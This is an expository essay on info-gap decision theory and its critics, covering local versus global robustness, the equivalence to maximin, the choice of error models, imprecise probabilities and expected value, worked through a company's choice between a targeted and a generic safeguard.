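The real failure of captive breeding does not prove that an info-gap analysis would have prevented it. Regan and colleagues list several possible explanations: the probabilities and survival figures may have been wrong, the rhinoceros may have been unlucky, or the original analysis may have left out a cause of decline. Their own calculation deals only with wrong figures. It assumes that the four causes in the table are the only ones, so it does not count any protection an option gives against a fifth.

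### Tomorrow's discoveries

In *Positivism and Its Limitations for Strategic Intelligence* (2018), Ben-Haim argues that there is a limit to how much estimates about human affairs can be improved. He draws on an argument that the economist G. L. S. Shackle and the philosopher Karl Popper made independently. What people do depends on what they know, and nobody can know today what people will discover tomorrow, because then it would already have been discovered. Tomorrow's behaviour therefore depends partly on something no one can model today.

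Engineers can often learn the laws that govern a physical system and use them to control it, because those laws do not change. Ben-Haim thinks human behaviour follows such laws only in part. He concludes that planners should use their knowledge mainly to find where a plan is vulnerable, and less to predict its outcome.

Ben-Haim's example is the Tet offensive of January 1968, when communist forces surprised the Americans with attacks across South Vietnam during the Tet holiday. American analysts had seen unusual military preparations for months, but they believed the Vietnamese considered the holiday too sacred for fighting, and they interpreted the preparations to fit that belief. If they had asked how much of their knowledge could be wrong without changing their conclusion, they would have found that the conclusion depended on this one assumption. He admits this is easier to see in hindsight.

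He also applies the idea without measurements. Suppose commanders judge a counterinsurgency campaign by five yes-or-no questions and will change strategy only if all five answers favour a change. If the strategy does need changing, one wrong answer is enough to prevent the change. A rule that requires only four favourable answers tolerates one mistake.

This is a strong argument for modesty about forecasts where the danger comes from people, such as saboteurs, rivals or users who find a new purpose for a machine. It is weaker for purely physical hazards, such as a crack in a pressure vessel, which grows according to stable laws whether or not anyone has looked for it. But a discovery that nobody can forecast is also missing from U(h), unless it acts by changing the value of a quantity that the analyst has already included.

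### When greater robustness means a greater chance of success

Info-gap theory calculates robustness without probabilities, so a more robust option may be less likely to succeed than a less robust one. Ben-Haim acknowledges this in *When is Non-Probabilistic Robustness a Good Probabilistic Bet?* (2011) and looks for conditions under which it cannot happen. He calls the results *proxy theorems*. When one applies, a decision-maker who chooses the most robust option also gets the best chance of meeting the requirement, without needing to know that probability.

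The simplest case has a single uncertain number, such as the load on a beam. If two beams are under the same even load, and one holds up to 10 kilonewtons per metre and the other up to 8, the stronger beam survives every load that the weaker one survives. It is therefore at least as likely to hold, whatever the probabilities of the different loads. Ben-Haim proves the general result for any outcome that changes in only one direction as the uncertain number rises, provided the sets are the same for every option and the requirement is one-sided, such as "no more than 10". Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on Robust-Satisficing Behavior* (2020) extend this to several uncertain quantities, as long as they combine into one number in the same way for every option.

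Another theorem covers options with different errors. Suppose a buyer needs a pump to last 6 years. Pump A has an estimated life of 10 years with a typical error of 4, and pump B has an estimated life of 8 years with a typical error of 1. If the sets grow in proportion to the typical errors, A's robustness is (10 − 6)/4 = 1 and B's is (8 − 6)/1 = 2. If the true lives follow bell curves with those centres and spreads, A has an 84% chance of lasting long enough and B has a 98% chance. B is at least as likely as A to last under curves of other shapes too, provided that both pumps' errors follow the same shape once adjusted for the estimates and typical errors, and that those figures are right.

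According to the abstract of the journal version, *Robust satisficing and the probability of survival* (2014), the most general theorem gives necessary and sufficient conditions. The main condition, which Ben-Haim calls *coherence*, is roughly that the sets must reflect enough of the true probability distribution to adjust for how it differs between options. The theorem also requires that the uncertainty reduce to a single number and that the loss either only rise or only fall as that number increases.

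But someone who does not know the distribution cannot check whether the sets are coherent with it. Ben-Haim answers that competition can select coherent models, because animals that unknowingly forage according to one survive more often than those that do not. This could work for animals that look for food every day, or for firms that make many similar investments. It offers little help to a company choosing one safeguard against hazards it has never met, because there are no repeated trials to weed out bad models.

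The theorems also usually don't cover two-sided targets. When a central bank tries to keep output close to its potential, for example, a policy that makes output less likely to exceed the upper limit tends to make it more likely to fall below the lower one. Safety requirements are often one-sided, so the theorems are more likely to apply to them.

### The two safeguards as the error grows

The company choosing between the targeted safeguard T and the generic safeguard G already has a system model: its expected yearly loss is 10r + 100x with T and 40r + 40x with G. Its limit on that loss is still 10 a year. Its best estimates are r = 0.10 listed incidents a year and x = 0 unlisted ones.

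For the uncertainty model, suppose that at horizon h, r lies within 0.10h of 0.10 and x lies between 0 and 0.10wh. The team has to choose w, which determines how fast the range for unlisted incidents grows compared with the range for listed ones. When h is 1, r could be as high as 0.20, double its estimate, and x could be as high as 0.10 if w is 1 or 0.20 if w is 2.

Both losses are highest when r and x are as high as the horizon allows. The worst case is 1 + h + 10wh with T and 4 + 4h + 4wh with G. Setting each equal to 10 gives the robustness:

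- T: 9 / (1 + 10w)
- G: 6 / (4 + 4w)

| w | Robustness of T | Robustness of G | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.00 | 1.50 | T |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.75 | T |
| 1.25 | 0.67 | 0.67 | Tie |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.50 | G |

This is an innovation dilemma, with T as the innovation. T has a lower predicted loss than G, 1 against 4, but it does nothing about unlisted incidents. When w is 2, the two curves cross at a loss limit of 8. T is more robust for a company that must lose less than 8 a year, and G is more robust for one that can accept a loss above 8.

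The choice of w does not always matter. If w is 0.5 or less, T's worst case grows no faster than G's, so T is more robust at any limit above its predicted loss. If the company's limit is above 1 but no higher than 6, T is more robust whatever the value of w, because G's predicted loss of 4 leaves too little margin below the limit. The case for the generic safeguard therefore requires both a high w and a company that can tolerate a fairly large loss.

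Opportuneness would break the tie at w = 1.25 in favour of T. With T, a windfall loss of 0.5 becomes possible when h is 0.5, since r could then be as low as 0.05. With G, h must reach 0.875. Unlisted incidents don't affect this comparison, because the estimate already puts them at 0 and they cannot be lower.

If the company knew that r was exactly 0.10, the proxy theorem for a single uncertain number would help it. T would then stay within the limit for x up to 0.09, and G for x up to 0.15. G would succeed whenever T did, so it would be at least as likely to succeed, whatever the probabilities and for any w above 0. This is probably the best argument info-gap theory can provide for a generic safeguard, and it requires no estimate of how likely the unlisted incidents are.

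In fact the company is unsure about both numbers, and they cannot be combined into one because T and G give them different weights. Robustness can then be a poor guide to the chance of success. If w = 1, T is the more robust choice. But if r really is 0.10 and x is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.12, T meets the limit half the time, while G always does. T would be more likely to meet the limit if listed incidents were far more common than expected and unlisted ones were rare.

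If w is 0, x stays at 0 however large the horizon h becomes. The model then leaves out the unlisted hazards that G was meant to stop, so G gets no credit for stopping them, while T looks able to survive a tenfold rise in listed incidents. An analyst who never thought of including x would get the same result without noticing that anything was missing.

The theory's account of the unknown does not remove this problem. In *Managing innovation dilemmas* (2019), Ben-Haim explains an "unknown unknown" as a case where people know neither the probabilities nor how wrong their current understanding is. Both can be true of a quantity already in the model. Keynote slides from the Technion (2022) mention a more severe kind of uncertainty, in which the set of possible events is unknown, and describe it as "barely manageable".

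A team that does include x still has to choose w, which means judging how far off the figure for unlisted hazards might be compared with the figure for listed ones. Nothing in the company's records shows whether w should be 1 or 2, yet the choice between the safeguards depends on it.

The team could look for evidence outside the company, such as the record of rockets and reactors, where unknown and underappreciated risks were commonly four or five times as large as known ones. But if the team trusted that ratio enough to use it to set w, it would also have a reason to raise its best estimate of x from 0 to about 0.40. The predicted loss would then be 41 a year with T and 20 a year with G. Both safeguards would fail even if the estimate were exactly right, so both would have a robustness of 0.

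## The case against info-gap's measure of robustness

When the company's team moved its best estimate of x from 0 to about 0.40, the robustness of both safeguards fell to 0. Info-gap scores can depend this heavily on the estimate because they measure how large a departure from it an option can tolerate. Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, argues that this makes the theory unsuitable for severe uncertainty, which is what Ben-Haim designed it for. Other critics, including a former user of the theory, object to how analysts measure distance from the estimate and to unstated judgements of plausibility in the analysis.

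### The neighbourhood of a poor estimate

A hypothetical case illustrates Sniedovich's main objection. An uncertain quantity u lies between 0 and 1,000, and the best estimate is 10. Plan P is acceptable if u is at most 20. Plan Q is acceptable unless u is between 15 and 16.

At horizon h, the analyst considers every value within h of 10. When h is 5, the values run from 5 to 15 and both plans pass. Any larger h includes values just above 15, where Q fails, so Q's robustness is 5. P passes until the values reach 20, so its robustness is 10. Info-gap theory therefore ranks P above Q, although P is acceptable over 2% of the range and Q over 99.9%.

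P has more local robustness, which is tolerance of errors around one estimate, while Q has more global robustness, which is acceptable performance over the whole state space. Sniedovich (2007), in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty*, proves that the size of the state space doesn't affect the info-gap result, provided the space extends at least slightly beyond the largest set that the most robust option tolerates. P and Q would score 10 and 5 whether the upper limit on u was 25 or a billion. Under severe uncertainty the estimate is by assumption poor, so Sniedovich sees no reason to choose between options based on the values around it.

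The percentages are not neutral either. They weight all parts of the range equally, much as Laplace's rule does, and nobody has shown that u is as likely to be near 900 as near 10. It is fairer to compare only the values at which each plan fails. P fails above 20 and Q fails between 15 and 16, so P is less likely to fail than Q only if u is more likely to be between 15 and 16 than above 20.

That depends on the quality of the estimate. Suppose the possible values follow a bell curve centred on 10 and cut off at 0. If the typical error is 5, P has a 98% chance of being acceptable and Q has 96%. If the typical error is 10, P's chance drops to 81% while Q's stays at 96%. The info-gap calculation is the same in both cases, so it ranks P above Q in both, which is right in the first case and badly wrong in the second.

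Mark Burgman, an ecologist who has worked with info-gap theory, defended the local question in 2008, as quoted in *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making* (Sniedovich, 2008). Burgman argued that managers eventually have to commit to one plan, such as buying a particular reserve, and then want to know how far reality can depart from their estimate before the plan fails. Sniedovich answered that conservation researchers had used the theory to find robust decisions under severe uncertainty, not to check a decision they had already made.

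Sniedovich accepts that data and experience can sometimes justify an estimate, but he does not count such cases as severe uncertainty. In his view, supporters of info-gap theory must give up either the claim that it handles severe uncertainty or the single estimate it depends on.

This choice is a little too stark, because a poor estimate can still be informative. In the bell-curve example, the info-gap ranking was correct even though the estimate was typically off by half its value. The objection also does not apply to two beams under the same even load, because the stronger beam survives every load that the weaker one survives and is therefore more robust both locally and globally. It applies when each option fails under some conditions that the other survives, which is common when options differ in kind, as targeted and generic safeguards do.

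An analyst could also repeat the calculation from several starting estimates. If the estimate is 500, P fails at the estimate itself and scores 0, while Q scores 484. This shows that the ranking depends on the estimate, but not which estimate to use.

Sniedovich makes the same point with an investor who divides a budget between two securities and needs a return of at least 10. If their estimated values are 16 and 14, the most robust division is 60% and 40%, which tolerates an error of about 7.2. If both estimates are 20, the most robust division is 50% each, which tolerates an error of about 14.1. As the estimates shift from 10 and 20 to 20 and 10, the first security's share of the most robust division rises from 0% to 100%. The investor therefore has no reason to prefer any of these divisions without a reason to prefer the estimates behind it.

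### Maximin with a different payoff

Ben-Haim called info-gap theory "radically different from all current theories of decision under uncertainty" in the books that set it out. Sniedovich shows that the theory's measure of robustness is a special case of maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald introduced to decision theory in the 1940s.

Wald's rule treats a decision as a game. The decision-maker chooses d, and then an imaginary opponent, called Nature, chooses the state s that is worst for that decision. In symbols, the decision-maker looks for

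max over d of [ min over s in S(d) of f(d, s) ]

where S(d) is the set of states open to Nature after d, and f(d, s) is the payoff. Info-gap robustness follows in five steps.

1. Let the decision be a pair (a, h), made up of an option and a horizon of uncertainty.
2. Let Nature choose any u in U(h).
3. Let the payoff be h if L(a, u) ≤ Lc, meaning that the option meets the performance requirement, and 0 if it does not.
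4. Nature can bring the payoff down to 0 if U(h) contains even one u that breaks the requirement. If it contains none, the payoff is h.
5. For each option, the decision-maker therefore wants the largest h at which no u in U(h) breaks the requirement. That number is ĥ(a, Lc), the option's info-gap robustness. Maximising over the options as well gives the info-gap choice.

The beam from the previous section had an estimated load of 4 kilonewtons per metre and broke above 10. If the engineer names a horizon of 6, the highest load Nature can choose is 10, so the beam holds and the payoff is 6. If the engineer names 7, Nature chooses a load of 11, the beam breaks, and the payoff is 0. The engineer's best choice is 6, which is the beam's robustness.

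*A classical decision theoretic perspective on worst-case analysis* (Sniedovich, 2011) gives a shorter and more general proof, which applies whenever someone maximises a quantity subject to a condition that must hold in every possible state. The proof sets the payoff for breaking the condition to minus infinity instead of 0, so the decision-maker avoids breaking it whenever possible.

The measure also has a more specific precedent, the *radius of stability*, which mathematicians began to use around 1960. It is the radius of the largest ball around a chosen point within which a system remains stable. If "stable" means that an option meets its requirement, and the sets U(h) are balls of radius h, the radius of stability is the info-gap robustness. Sniedovich (2010), in *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory*, treats the two as equivalent and takes this as further evidence that the theory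 is local.

One of Ben-Haim's two replies is that an info-gap model has no worst case, because the horizon of uncertainty can always grow. This is true of the family of sets as a whole, but each set usually has a worst case, and the robustness calculation uses it.

The better reply is that maximin and robust satisficing can lead to different choices. Ben-Haim, Dacso and colleagues made it in a 2009 paper on managing cholesterol, which Sniedovich quotes at length in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (Sniedovich, 2009). Someone who uses maximin decides how wrong the estimate could be, then picks the option with the smallest worst-case loss within that limit. A robust satisficer decides how large a loss is acceptable, then picks the option that tolerates the most error while keeping to it. An observer who sees only the final choice can describe it either way, by attributing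 suitable beliefs or requirements to the person, but the two people may still choose differently if the options' robustness curves cross.

In the company's case, with w, the weight on unlisted incidents, set at 2, the worst-case loss at horizon h is 1 + 21h for T and 4 + 12h for G. A manager who believes that h could be as high as 0.5 and minimises the worst-case loss picks G, because its loss would be 10 and T's would be 11.5. A manager who cannot accept a loss above 6 picks T, because it stays within that limit up to a horizon of about 0.24, and G only up to about 0.17. Learning that the true horizon is 0.5 would not change the second manager's ranking, although it would show that neither safeguard can guarantee a loss of 6 or less.

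Sniedovich replies that this compares info-gap theory with only one maximin model, in which the analyst fixes the horizon in advance, and that info-gap could differ from that model and still belong to the maximin family. Some users of the theory seem to accept the relationship. Wintle and colleagues, in a passage quoted in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (Sniedovich, 2011), write that info-gap "generalizes the maximin strategy".

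Info-gap's measure of robustness is provably a maximin model, but Ben-Haim is right that his satisficer needs different information from the usual user of maximin. A company may know what loss would bankrupt it without knowing how wrong its figures are. The equivalence refutes the claim that the measure is new, but it does not make any info-gap ranking wrong. Sniedovich agrees, and objects only to applying maximin solely in the neighbourhood of one estimate.

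The equivalence shows that the measure is cautious in the sense that a single failing value counts as much as a thousand. Q lost to P because of a strip one unit wide, and would still have lost if the strip had been a millionth of a unit wide.

### How to measure distance from the estimate

An analyst needs a way to compare errors before saying that one option tolerates a larger error than another. Suppose coolant should flow through a reactor at about 10 litres a second. Design A fails if the flow drops below 4, and design B fails if it rises above 18. An analyst who measures error in litres a second finds that A tolerates an error of 6 and B an error of 8, so B is more robust by this measure.

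Another analyst measures error as a factor, so at horizon h the flow can range from 10/(1 + h) to 10 × (1 + h). A tolerates h up to 1.5, where the lowest flow is 10/2.5 = 4. B tolerates h up to 0.8, where the highest flow is 10 × 1.8 = 18. A is now more robust, although the designs, the estimate and the requirement are the same.

Michael McCarthy, an ecologist who had published several info-gap studies before coming to agree with the critics, found this kind of dependence in a realistic problem. In *Contending with uncertainty in conservation management decisions* (2014), he considers a manager who must decide how long to search a site for an invasive plant. Searching longer costs more but lowers the chance that the plant is present but undetected. The manager is unsure how quickly searchers would find the plant and how much more control would cost if they missed it.

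McCarthy let these two quantities vary around their estimates, adding an error at the upper end in one version and multiplying in another. The search time with the greatest robustness depended on the version, on the starting estimates, and on how fast one quantity's range grew compared with the other's, which w controls in the company's problem. McCarthy calls the choice between adding and multiplying "largely arbitrary", so a manager with no reason to prefer either version has no basis for choosing a search time.

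Supporters of info-gap theory can answer that probabilists have the same difficulty, because their results often depend on which distribution they choose. McCarthy agrees, but thinks this counts against info-gap theory. An analyst needs roughly a central value and a description of how possible values spread around it to define a probability distribution, and needs a central value and a rule for how the sets spread around it to define an info-gap model. McCarthy sees no reason to expect that a manager who knows too little to choose the distribution can choose the sets.

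The comparison is fair, but the two requirements differ. The sets specify which errors count as equally large, but not how much more likely a small error is than a large one. They therefore require less information than a probability distribution, and an engineer sometimes has that information. If a flow meter's maker guarantees its readings to within a certain percentage, it makes sense to measure error as a proportion. An unidentified hazard has no such instrument or guarantee, so the engineer has no such reason to prefer one scale over another.

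### How ecologists used the theory

Much of the argument has taken place in ecology, where info-gap theory became popular in the 2000s, particularly in Australia. *Severe uncertainty and info‐gap decision theory* (Hayes, Barry and colleagues, 2013) reviewed how ecologists had applied it. According to McCarthy, they counted more than 20 studies.

They found that the studies dealt almost entirely with uncertainty about the values of the numbers in a model. The studies usually ignored uncertainty about the model's structure and about whether errors in one number are correlated with errors in another, though both can be just as severe. The theory itself allows for more, since Ben-Haim's sets can contain different functions as well as different numbers. But when people say they have made a decision robust to severe uncertainty, they may mean only that they have varied a few parameters.

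Hayes and colleagues list four concerns about info-gap theory in practice. Sniedovich and McCarthy also raise three of them: results are sensitive to the initial estimates, the analysis is local, and the choice of error model is arbitrary. The fourth is that analysts introduce ideas of plausibility ad hoc, although the theory is supposed to work without them.

In the rhinoceros study by Regan and colleagues, the new reserve tolerated errors of up to about 34%. Managers can use that figure to rank the reserve against the other options, but to decide whether it is safe enough they must also judge whether errors above 34% are plausible, and info-gap theory gives them no way to do that. Managers who take the ranking as a guide to success also make a judgement of this kind, because they assume that errors near the estimate deserve more attention than errors far from it.

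Hayes and colleagues call this use of plausibility "incompatible with the theory's core premise", in a passage that Sniedovich quotes on his 2008 page, which he later updated. Hayes had made the point more mildly in a 2011 report for an Australian risk research centre. According to extracts in Sniedovich's commentary on that report, *The CSIRO Report (Keith Hayes, 2011)*, analysts who turn to info-gap theory to avoid specifying probabilities "may be disappointed" to learn that they have to specify plausibility instead.

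In the 2011 report, Hayes writes that the theory's greatest strength is that it puts uncertainty at the centre of the decision. If the preferred option changes at a point where robustness is low, people can see from the analysis that they do not yet know enough to choose reliably. But two equally credible experts may offer different starting estimates that lead to different options, and the theory gives no way to decide which expert to follow.

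Part of this criticism does not apply to Ben-Haim, because he does not treat a high robustness score as proof that an option is safe. Anyone who follows him still has to decide when a score is high enough, and would do better to argue openly about which errors are plausible than to rely on the score alone.

### The exchange of 2014

Sniedovich took the dispute to *Ecological Applications* in 2012, warning ecologists in *Fooled by local robustness* that radius-of-stability models are "utterly unsuitable" when the range of possibilities is vast and nobody can say which are likely. Burgman and Helen Regan, who had both worked on the rhinoceros study, replied in a letter in 2014.

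Their practical defence, as McCarthy quotes it, was that people often cannot reliably guess probability distributions, and that it may be "more expeditious" to set a horizon of uncertainty around a model and ask how stable the ranking of decisions is. They considered such analysis useful in conservation, and thought that whether it deals with "severe" uncertainty might be a matter of semantics.

Burgman and Regan had said that info-gap theory filled a gap in ecological applications. Sniedovich (2014), in *Response to Burgman and Regan*, answered that there was no gap, because ecologists could already use maximin and the radius of stability, both decades old. He objected to their dismissing rigorous criticism as "haggling over terminology" and again called the theory "voodoo decision theory".

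The two sides disagreed less about the calculation than about what to claim for it. It is sensible to ask how stable a ranking is near an estimate, and the method's age is no reason to stop using it. But a manager who hears that a plan is robust under "severe" uncertainty may reasonably conclude that it will cope with conditions far from the estimate, and the analysis does not support that conclusion.

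McCarthy sided with the critics in the same year. He thought that Sniedovich's language and mathematics might have obscured the case against info-gap theory for many ecologists, but that the theory "does not appear to solve the problem that it purports to".

### Testing animals for disease

Troffaes and Gosling (2011), in *Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds*, found that info-gap choices often agree with those of better-established rules for deciding without exact probabilities. This counts against the claim that info-gap choices are irrational, since irrational choices should conflict with those rules. The study compares three methods for deciding how many animals to test in an imported herd of 250, and Troffaes and Gosling thank both Ben-Haim and Sniedovich in its acknowledgements.

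The cost per animal rises as more animals are tested, and testing 10 animals costs 81,000 units. If any animal tests positive, officials kill the whole herd, at a cost of 100,000. If an infected animal gets through, the cost is 10 million. Troffaes and Gosling assumed that the test is almost perfect and that infections occur independently. They treated the probability r that any given animal is infected as the main uncertainty.

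In the info-gap analysis, r could be anything from 0 to h. With a limit of 3 million on the expected loss, the most robust choice was to test 10 animals, which keeps the loss within the limit for any r up to about 1.5 in 1,000. With a limit of 1 million, the most robust choice was to test 4 animals, but this keeps the loss within the limit only for r up to about 0.4 in 1,000. A conventional analysis that gave r a probability distribution with a mean of 1.6 in 1,000 also recommended testing 10 animals, at an expected loss of about 3 million. Troffaes and Gosling did not find this agreement surprising, since both analyses assumed a similar degree of uncertainty.

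The third method used imprecise probabilities, which means representing uncertainty by a set of probability distributions instead of one. Here the set contained every distribution that keeps r between 0 and h. Two rules are common in this field:

- *Γ-minimax* (gamma-minimax) finds the highest expected loss that each option could have under any distribution in the set, and chooses the option for which this figure is lowest.
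- *Maximality* rejects an option only if some other option has a lower expected loss under every distribution in the set. It keeps all the rest, so it may not settle on one choice.

With h at about 1.5 in 1,000, maximality kept every choice from 1 to 10 tests. The info-gap choice for that horizon was 10 tests, the largest of these.

Troffaes and Gosling prove that the info-gap choice and the Γ-minimax choice are the same if the performance requirement equals L\*(h), the lowest worst-case expected loss that any option achieves at horizon h, and L\* is increasing at h. If L\* increases all the way from 0 to h, and the requirement equals L\* at some horizon in that interval, then every info-gap choice is also maximal at h. The result allows the sets U(h) to contain probability distributions as well as single values, as long as the sets only grow as h increases.

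Info-gap theory and Γ-minimax can rank the same options differently. Suppose that at horizon h one option has a worst-case loss of h and another has 1 + h, until both losses jump by 3 as soon as h exceeds 1. If the largest acceptable loss is 3, both options have a robustness of 1, so they rank equally under info-gap theory, although the first has the smaller loss at every horizon. Troffaes and Gosling think any reasonable person would side with Γ-minimax here, which favours the first option. They side with info-gap theory in another example, where two options lose nothing at first, but the first begins to lose when h passes 1 and the second only when h passes 2. At h = 1, the two rank equally under Γ-minimax, while info-gap theory with a limit of 0 favours the second.

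The theorem applies to the company's safeguards. With w at 2 and a limit of 10, G is the info-gap choice, with a robustness of 0.5, and also the Γ-minimax choice at that horizon. Maximality is more permissive and leaves the choice between G and T open, because T has the lower loss if x is 0. G's advantage therefore comes from considering only the worst case.

This is good evidence that if info-gap theory is a voodoo method in any sense, Γ-minimax is too. It does not answer the objection about locality, since both methods used the same sets. If the true infection rate were 1 in 10, neither analysis would have included it at any horizon the study reports.

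### Errors around an estimate worth trusting

Info-gap robustness can be used as a stress test when there are good grounds for the estimate. Sniedovich accepts that local analysis is informative in this case, and McCarthy's central criticism of info-gap is "not that it is unhelpful for local uncertainty analysis". For example, an engineer who has measured the load on a floor, and knows roughly how inaccurate the measurement is, can ask how much heavier the load could be before the floor fails. The answer is useful because the engineer can compare it with the known inaccuracy.

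The company could run this test on listed incidents if its estimate of r, 0.10 a year, comes from a long record. With x held at 0, T keeps the loss within 10 a year until r reaches 1.0, and G does until r reaches 0.25. If the record makes a rate above 0.20 implausible, both safeguards keep the loss within 10 at any plausible rate, so T's much higher score is no reason to prefer it.

No record supports the estimate of 0 for x. The team entered 0 because it had nothing else to enter, so there is no known error to compare with the distance from that estimate. The argument for G that relies least on the estimate uses the proxy theorem. If r is known to be 0.10, G stays within the limit whenever T does. That comparison depends on where each safeguard fails, and it would hold even if the team had never estimated x.

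## The probabilist view: use expected value, even with rough probabilities

A probabilist would tell the company's team to estimate x after all. On this view a rough probability is better than none, and people who claim to choose without probabilities have usually assumed some without saying so.

### Doing one's best

The philosopher John Broome takes this position on climate policy. He accepts that the evidence does not settle the probability of everything that might happen. In *Climate Matters* (2012), he advises using expected value anyway and doing "your best with probabilities and values" (quoted in Mogensen and Thorstad).

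The case for expected value rests on axioms, conditions that any rational set of preferences should meet. For example, someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. Broome (2012), in *Valuing Policies in Response to Climate Change*, points out that the axioms also apply where there are no objective probabilities. Broome (2013), in *A Small Chance of Disaster*, admits that the axioms are open to doubt but thinks the theory "nearer to the truth than the alternatives".

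Someone who maximises expected value takes unlikely disasters into account. A house fire is improbable, but it may be bad enough to justify buying a fire extinguisher. Broome complains that climate scientists report mainly the most likely outcomes, when the unlikely ones may matter more. More than half of the published estimates he discusses gave at least a 5% chance that doubling greenhouse gas concentrations would eventually warm the planet by more than 6.7°C. But expected value weights the worst case by its probability, so the worst case does not automatically decide the matter. A one in a hundred chance of billions of deaths amounts to tens of millions of expected deaths, roughly the number that Broome expects from the climate change that is likely to happen.

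The company's team made the mistake Broome describes when it entered 0 for x. Zero may be the most likely number of unlisted incidents, but x cannot be negative, so any chance that it is positive makes its expected value positive.

According to Mogensen and Thorstad, people turn to robust methods instead because they worry that an option that is best under their best-guess probabilities may be poor, or even catastrophic, under other probabilities that the evidence also allows. It therefore seems wise to check how the option does under many assumptions. Mogensen and Thorstad ask whether anyone can do this without bringing probabilities back in.

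### Counting futures

An RDM analyst who ranks options by the share of futures in which they pass must decide how much weight to give each future. The weights add up to one, and exactly one future will come true, so the weights behave like a probability distribution.

The weights can decide the result. In the company's original nine futures, G met the loss limit of 10 wherever T did, so the team could rank them without weights. If the team adds a higher rate of listed incidents, r = 0.30, with the same three values of x, T passes in eight of the twelve futures and G in seven. If it then also tests x = 0.15, which is within the existing range, T passes in eight of the sixteen futures and G in nine. The count now favours G only because the team has sampled one part of the range more densely, which has the same effect as treating that part as more likely.

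Some early advocates of robustness acknowledged this. In 1972 Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta considered planners who must make a first decision now and settle the rest later. They scored each first decision by the share of all acceptable long-run plans that it leaves open. If 10 of 20 possible plans are acceptable, and a decision leaves 6 of those 10 open, its robustness is 0.6. They noted that this method is equivalent to Laplace's rule with a value of 1 for an acceptable result and 0 for any other. In the example, Laplace's rule gives 6/20, or 0.3. It halves every decision's score, so the ranking stays the same.

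Lempert has said that RDM's preference for robust options was inspired by another early proposal, Starr's *domain criterion* of 1966. Starr thought that Laplace's rule depends too much on one assignment of probabilities. His criterion gives every possible assignment equal weight and selects the option that has the best expected value under the largest share of them.

In the earlier case, r is 0.10 and x is either 0.20, with probability p, or 0, so G has the lower expected loss whenever p is above 0.25. If p can be anything from 0 to 1, G is best for 75% of the assignments, so Starr's domain criterion picks G. But the statistician Leonard Savage had already objected to putting probabilities on probabilities, because they average out to a single probability. Weighting every value of p equally gives an average of 0.5 and an expected x of 0.10, so a team that used the domain criterion to avoid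 choosing a value for p would in effect have chosen 0.5.

The objection applies only to methods that count scenarios. Minimax regret and info-gap robustness depend on worst cases, so they need limits on the scenarios or a horizon of uncertainty, but no weights. Anyone who wants to infer that the more robust option is also more likely to succeed still needs a proxy theorem, and Ben-Haim cites work by Davidovitch showing that these theorems hold only under very strict conditions.

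### Sets of probabilities

People who distrust a single probability can use a set of them, as Troffaes and Gosling did for infected herds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares such a set to a committee whose members each have definite opinions. With a set, people can distinguish ignorance from evidence of even odds. If a coin lands heads in about half of a hundred tosses, someone has good reason to put the chance of heads at one half. For an untested coin, a single probability would probably also be one half, but a set can run from 0 to 1.

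Adam Elga, a philosopher who argues against such sets, gives an example closer to unlisted hazards. A stranger takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It is hard to name a single right probability that the next object will be toothpaste.

When different options have the highest expected utility under different probability distributions in a set, choosing between them requires a further rule. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, contrast three such rules, all of which agree with expected utility when the set contains only one distribution. Two of them, Γ-minimax and maximality, are the rules from the herd study. Γ-minimax selects the option with the lowest worst-case expected loss, while maximality rejects an option only if a single alternative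 has higher expected utility under every distribution. The third, *E-admissibility*, permits any option that has the highest expected utility under at least one distribution. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, works through a numerical example in which such rules give different results.

These decision rules also give different results for the company. If p can be anything from 0 to 1, the expected loss is between 1 and 21 with T and between 4 and 12 with G. Γ-minimax selects G. E-admissibility and maximality permit both, since T has the lower expected loss when p is below 0.25 and G has the lower expected loss when p is above 0.25.

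Mogensen and Thorstad explain why someone who cares about robustness would reject all three rules. E-admissibility can permit a policy that is best under only one probability function in the set, however badly it does under the others, and maximality permits that policy too. Γ-minimax considers only each policy's worst expected value. A rule that averages the best and worst expected values still ignores those in between, so it could rank two tax policies as equals because they do equally well at the extremes, although one does much better under moderate conditions.

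The complaint in each case is that one or two members of the set outweigh many others. But a set of this kind has infinitely many members, so "many" still requires a measure, and Savage's objection seems to apply again.

Mogensen and Thorstad reply that weights on the members of the set are probabilities only if exactly one member is correct and people do not know which. Philosophers such as James Joyce deny that any member is correct, because they think incomplete evidence calls for an imprecise opinion, which only the whole set represents. If so, the weights do not measure how likely each member is to be correct, and there is no reason to average the members into one probability.

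Mogensen and Thorstad acknowledge that this reply has limits. Writers on RDM often describe probabilities as "unknown", which suggests that a correct probability exists. The reply also does not help analysts who count futures rather than probability distributions, because one of those futures will occur. RDM analysts usually count futures, so the objection applies to most of their work.

Probabilists also object to the sets themselves. Elga imagines two bets on a coin of unknown bias. The first loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the second does the reverse. Each has an expected value somewhere between −10 and 15, so someone who uses a set may decline each bet as it is offered. Yet anyone who accepts both is certain to gain 5. Elga at first argued that no rule for sets could forbid declining both, but later acknowledged that some do.

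A more practical difficulty is *belief inertia*, in which a set that is wide enough never narrows. Suppose the company runs for ten years without an unlisted incident. If x were 0.20, the chance of that would be about 14%, so the record is good evidence that x is 0. A team whose set for p ran from 0.1 to 0.9 would have narrowed it to about 0.01 to 0.55. After 17 such years the upper end would be below 0.25, and the team would pick T even under Γ-minimax. But a team that started with every value from 0 to 1, to be completely open-minded about unlisted hazards, would still have that full range however long the record, and so would learn nothing about them.

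### Good enough or best?

Starr's criterion counts the cases in which an option is best, while RDM usually counts those in which it is good enough. Both favor robust options, so wanting robustness is not by itself a reason to satisfice.

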